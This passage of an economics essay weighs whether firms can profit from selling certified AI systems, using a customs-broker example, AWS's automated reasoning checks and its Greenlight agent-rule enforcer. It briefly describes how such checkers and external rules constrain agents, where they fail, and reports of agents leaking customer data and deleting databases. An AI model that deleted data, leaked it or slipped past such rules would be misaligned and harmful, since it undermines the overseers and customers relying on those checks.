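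Office work meets only one of the five conditions. An extra $30 a month for an assistant is small next to the $6,000 a month an employee costs, so price alone would rarely stop a company from buying assurance. But no standard requires it for drafting emails or summarising meetings, most mistakes waste a few minutes, and the models change several times a year. A tested system that only summarised meetings would also lack the main attraction of a general model, which is that an employee can use it for the next task too.

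## What keeps a premium and what erodes it

Buyers could keep paying for assurance for decades without any one seller making much money from it. Dozens of companies might sell well-tested customs software for a few cents more than a general model, which would be good for safety but earn each company little. If companies foresee this, perhaps none will want to pay for the first certificate.

### How many certified sellers a market can support

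Suppose a certificate costs $5 million and lasts two years, and a narrow system costs no more to run than the general model. If brokers send 20 million declarations through verified narrow systems in those two years, at a premium of $1.30 each, the premiums total $26 million, which covers certificates for at most five sellers.

| Certified sellers | Profit per seller at a $1.30 premium | Premium at which sellers break even |
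|---|---|---|
| 1 | $21.0 million | $0.25 |
| 2 | $8.0 million | $0.50 |
| 3 | $3.7 million | $0.75 |
| 5 | $0.2 million | $1.25 |
| 6 | −$0.7 million | $1.50 |

The premium probably won't stay at $1.30 if there are five sellers. If their systems and certificates are identical, they will undercut each other, as in Shaked and Sutton's model. Each has already spent $5 million on its certificate, so it gains from any sale at a premium above zero. In theory, they keep cutting prices until the premium almost disappears and every seller loses nearly all of its $5 million.

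A company that expects such a price war won't challenge a seller that already has a certificate. The first seller may therefore remain the only one and keep charging $1.30. In practice, products are rarely identical and large customers often want a second supplier, so two or three sellers could survive with a smaller premium.

Cheaper verification increases the use of assured systems but reduces what sellers earn on each sale. Suppose the 20 million declarations are half of all those filed, because brokers' exposure to losses is spread evenly from zero to $40,000, and that three sellers compete until the premium just covers their certificates. At $5 million per certificate, the premium settles at about 52 cents, and 72% of declarations go through assured systems. If AI-written proofs cut the cost to $2 million, the premium falls to about 19 cents and the share rises to 81%. The three sellers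 then collect $6 million in total instead of $15 million.

Buyers also stop paying a premium for a certificate once every product has it, as happened with the government's C2 security rating. If a new legal minimum forced the general model's developer to halve the model's failure rate on customs work, the most a broker should pay for the narrow system would drop from $1.30 to 30 cents.

### Better general models and longer jobs

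Improvements in general models can also eliminate the premium, without any law. If the general model's serious errors halve every year, the largest premium worth paying falls from $1.30 to zero in about 18 months. A sole seller that always charges as much as brokers will pay then collects about $8 million over the two years instead of $26 million, which is enough to pay for one certificate but not two.

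But buyers may respond to a more reliable model by giving it longer jobs. Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), said at a conference in December 2026 that an AI agent with a 0.1% error rate would succeed only about 35% of the time over 1,000 steps (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*). The figure is closer to 37%. Cutting the error rate to 0.01% raises the success rate to 90%, but a job of 10,000 steps brings it back to 37%. This arithmetic assumes that a single error ruins the job and the agent never corrects itself, which is too pessimistic for agents that test their own work. Even so, the gap in failure rates may close on short tasks and stay open on long ones.

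### General models sold with a verified checker

A seller can also attach a checker to a general model, as AWS has done since August 2025 with Automated Reasoning checks. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) recommends the service to companies in regulated industries, the same customers that a seller of verified narrow systems would approach.

An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, describe how it works:

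1. The customer uploads a document containing its rules, such as a refund policy. A language model translates it into logical rules, which the customer's experts can correct.
2. When a chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the question and answer into the same logical language. If their translations disagree, the software reports that the answer is ambiguous.
3. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic, works out whether the answer follows from the rules, contradicts them or could be either true or false.

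In one of their examples, a park charges $50 for admission, with discounts for older visitors and the low season, and sells credits that cut the price further. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a low-season visit, and a chatbot says no. Without credits, the visit costs $35.75, so the answer looks right. The solver found that the visitor could get in for about $35.34 by buying $15 of credits for $9. Two Claude models from 2025 had accepted the chatbot's answer.

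Only the solver's step is a proof, and everything before it depends on language models. An and colleagues tested the whole process three times on each of 563 answers about policy documents, a third of which were flawed. They used rules that no expert had corrected, and compared the service with language models that simply judged the answers.

| Method | Valid answers approved | Flawed answers approved | Approvals that were correct |
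|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, three translations | 14.9% | 1.8% | 94.4% |
| AWS's checks, one translation | 28.0% | 4.8% | 92.2% |
| Three language models as judges | 32.4% | 5.4% | 92.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge, with extended thinking | 55.0% | 8.8% | 92.7% |

AWS advertises "up to 99% accuracy" in *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). *Prove It, Part 2* (Buliani, Chunawala and colleagues, 2026) goes further and states that more than 99% of the service's approvals were correct. In the test above, 10 of its 179 approvals were wrong, so the right figure is 94.4%. The 99% is probably what An and colleagues call soundness, the share of all decisions, including rejections, that are not wrong approvals. A checker that rejected everything would score 100% on this measure.

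These results would still matter to the customs broker. Its general model makes a serious error in one of every 10,000 declarations, and the service was about eight times as likely to approve a valid answer as a flawed one. If the same rates held for customs work, about one in 83,000 approved declarations would contain a serious error, close to the narrow system's rate of one in 100,000.

The broker could then skip its 60-cent second review for the 15% of declarations that the service approved. If the broker reviews everything, the narrow system is worth at most 10 cents more than the general model, and the service lowers that maximum to about 2 cents. Using Claude as the judge would reduce the premium further. About one in 63,000 of its approvals would be wrong, but they would cover 55% of declarations, so the narrow system would have to be about 16 cents cheaper than the general model.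 An ordinary AI reviewer with no proof behind it may therefore be the biggest threat to a seller of assurance.

This calculation is only a rough guide, because nobody appears to have run the test on customs declarations. An and colleagues also made most of the flawed answers by altering correct ones, for instance by deleting a condition, and language models' own mistakes may be harder to catch. *Certified Correctness in Neural Constraint Reasoning Requires Symbolic Integration*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that even strong AI judges approve too many wrong answers for work where violations must stay below 1%, and therefore calls for a formal checker to make the final decision.

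AWS's results improve when experts correct the rules. For an airline's refund policy, several hours of corrections raised the share of valid answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to none. But that test included only 18 flawed answers, so the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as 15%.

Buliani and colleagues put the price of checking 100,000 short chatbot answers at $13.60, compared with $80,000 for staff review. The comparison leaves out the cost of reviewing answers that the checking service doesn't approve. If staff had to review 85% of the 100,000 answers, that would still cost about $68,000. A company can reduce this cost by having the chatbot revise rejected answers. In An and colleagues' test with six businesses' policies, three rounds of revision raised the share of approved answers from 9% to 46%.

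### What the checker misses

The solver can reach the right verdict from a faulty translation. Singh, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Solver Verdicts*, examined 950 machine translations of logic problems. In 260 of them, the solver's verdict was correct even though the translation didn't match the reference version. This can happen when a model turns "more than" into "less than", for example. The researchers trained a language model to detect these errors, and it ranked a faithful translation above a faulty one about 96% of the time. The detector helps, but it adds another fallible model to the process.

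The rules may also leave out something important. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who uses a fake doctor's note to claim the right to hand in homework late. The service might approve the claim if no rule covers whether the note is genuine. The service doesn't detect hidden instructions from attackers, and it only reports problems, so the customer's own software has to block a bad answer.

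Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026) point out in *Logical Soundness is not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs* that a statement can follow from the rules and still mislead people. If an airline refunds passengers after a five-hour delay, a chatbot can truthfully say that they will get a refund if they are delayed by ten hours. A passenger delayed by six hours may then never ask for one.

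### Limits on what an agent can do

AWS announced a second product, Greenlight, on 1 December 2026. It checks an agent's actions instead of its statements. Wheatley (2026) reports in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* that it is available as a preview. A company describes its rules in ordinary language, and Greenlight turns them into formal ones. Pogorelec (2026) explains in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* that it then blocks any tool use that would break them.

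The rules operate outside the agent, so the agent can't read or change them. CBINEWS's *AWS推出Greenlight* (2026) quotes the analyst Frank Dickson as saying that the new feature is a solver that checks every possible order of actions for violations before the rules take effect. The solver can find permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together, such as reading client files and sending email.

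This kind of proof works better for actions than for statements, because an agent's request to use a tool already has a fixed format with named fields. But Dickson notes that the proof assumes the tools return accurate results. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", Greenlight's guarantee doesn't cover the consequences. It also doesn't cover mistakes in the rules.

Greenlight works with general coding agents, including Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A broker could use a similar tool to stop an agent from filing high-value declarations without approval, but the tool couldn't guarantee the right tariff code. If half of the general model's serious errors broke rules that a checker could enforce, the largest premium for the narrow system would fall to 30 cents, which would pay for better judgement.

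### What protects a certified seller

A seller that is alone in the market gains about $1.1 million for each month a rival waits for its certificate, at 20 million declarations over two years. Slow recertification also delays the first seller's own updates, so it helps that seller most where products last for years, as with QNX in cars.

A long record of use is harder to copy than a certificate. After 20 million declarations, the first seller would have made about 200 serious errors and could estimate its failure rate to within about 14%. A new company would have to rely on tests. If the assessor demanded 300,000 declarations without a serious error, a system with the same error rate as the first seller's would have only a 5% chance of passing. To have a good chance, the newcomer would need a much safer system or a larger test that allowed a few errors.

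Catalini and colleagues expect records of failure to become a lasting advantage. From records such as experts' corrections to drafts and logs of near misses, a company can learn what its AI should reject. Old firms in finance, healthcare and aviation have decades of this material, and general models can't learn it from public data. Catalini and colleagues therefore advise most companies to rent a general model and own the system that checks it. An established customs firm that followed this advice might keep charging for assurance after replacing its narrow model with Claude or GPT.

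Switching costs also protect sellers. If a broker that files 100,000 declarations a year would have to spend $50,000 to connect a new system to its software, a rival must charge 50 cents less per declaration for the broker to recover that cost in a year. AWS's customers may face similar costs. The analyst Shashi Bellamkonda told CBINEWS that AWS had not published terms for moving Greenlight's rules to another supplier. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance* that Garman told consultants and resellers that customers "need your help" to put the tools into use. Some of what buyers spend on assurance will therefore go to the people who install the tools.

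### Whether the protection rewards safety

Companies may gain these advantages more by arriving first than by being safe. Catalini and colleagues predict that a checking system will be very hard to displace once a regulator has approved it, partly because customers value an unbroken record of compliance. A newcomer with a safer product could then lose to an older company with a longer compliance record.

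A verified product can sell for more because regulators have removed the unverified alternatives, as happened with the gout drug colchicine. American companies sold it for decades without FDA approval, for about 9 cents a pill. URL Pharma ran trials, won approval in 2009 and received three years of exclusive rights to market it for gout attacks. The FDA then ordered the unapproved versions off the market, and the price rose to nearly $5. The trials made treatment safer by showing that a low dose worked about as well as the usual high one, with fewer side effects. But patients paid the new price because they had no alternative, so we can infer little from it about how much they valued the evidence.

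Certification can also favour companies that arrive later. The health economist Ariel Dora Stern found in 2017 that the first maker of a new type of high-risk medical device waited about seven months longer for FDA approval than the makers that followed. Small firms were less likely to go first. Approval was faster where the FDA had published objective guidelines, which suggests that such guidelines could lower the barrier to entry while keeping the incentive for safety. If an assessor kept a shared set of 300,000 customs declarations with expert answers, each new company would save the $1.5 million needed to make its own. The assessor would have to keep the set secret and renew it, or developers would train their systems to pass the test.

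### Demand after an accident

An accident could raise the premium by making buyers think general models fail more often. A broker that thought its general model failed once in 20,000 declarations would pay up to 30 cents extra for the narrow system. If a well-publicised failure convinced the broker that the rate was once in 10,000, it would pay up to $1.30 extra. An accident could also make buyers more averse to uncertainty, which Tomei and colleagues think companies underestimate when enthusiasm for AI is high.

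Studies of air travel suggest that a crash deters travellers only briefly. In July 1989 a DC-10 crashed at Sioux City, Iowa, killing more than 100 people. Arnold Barnett and two colleagues studied bookings afterwards and found that, for a short time, more than a third of the travellers who would otherwise have flown on a DC-10 avoided it. Within two months, bookings were only about 10% below the level expected without the crash. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman studied fatal crashes of American airlines from 1960 to 1985. They found that the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value on average. They also found little or no fall in passenger demand before the industry was deregulated in 1978, and only weak evidence of a fall afterwards.

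Toyota also recovered quickly. In January 2010 it stopped selling eight models in the United States because their accelerators could stick. Its American sales in February were 9% lower than a year earlier, but in March, when it offered interest-free loans, they were 41% higher. March 2009 was a very poor month for the whole industry, so the rise exaggerates the recovery. Toyota also had to give up some profit by offering the loans to win customers back.

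A two-month scare would do little to help a company that isn't certified yet. If an accident raised the premium by a dollar for two months, certified customs sellers would together collect about $1.7 million more, a third of the cost of one certificate. A company that applied because of the accident would probably get its certificate long after brokers had lost interest.

Accidents have a longer effect when they change the rules. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people, and American regulators grounded the aircraft for 20 months. Airlines were placing large orders for it again in 2021. But Congress had passed a law in December 2020 tightening the certification of new aircraft, and it applied whether or not passengers still remembered the crashes.

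No published figures seem to connect any AI incident of 2026 with a change in what firms bought. Wheatley links companies' caution about agents to stories of agents leaking customer data and deleting databases. Garman, who was launching a product to solve the problem of trust, said that customers often name it as the reason they keep agents out of live use. Neither account includes sales figures. Mzekandaba reports that most organisations respond by having people check each step an agent takes. An incident may therefore lead a company to spend more on checks by its own staff before it pays a seller for assurance.
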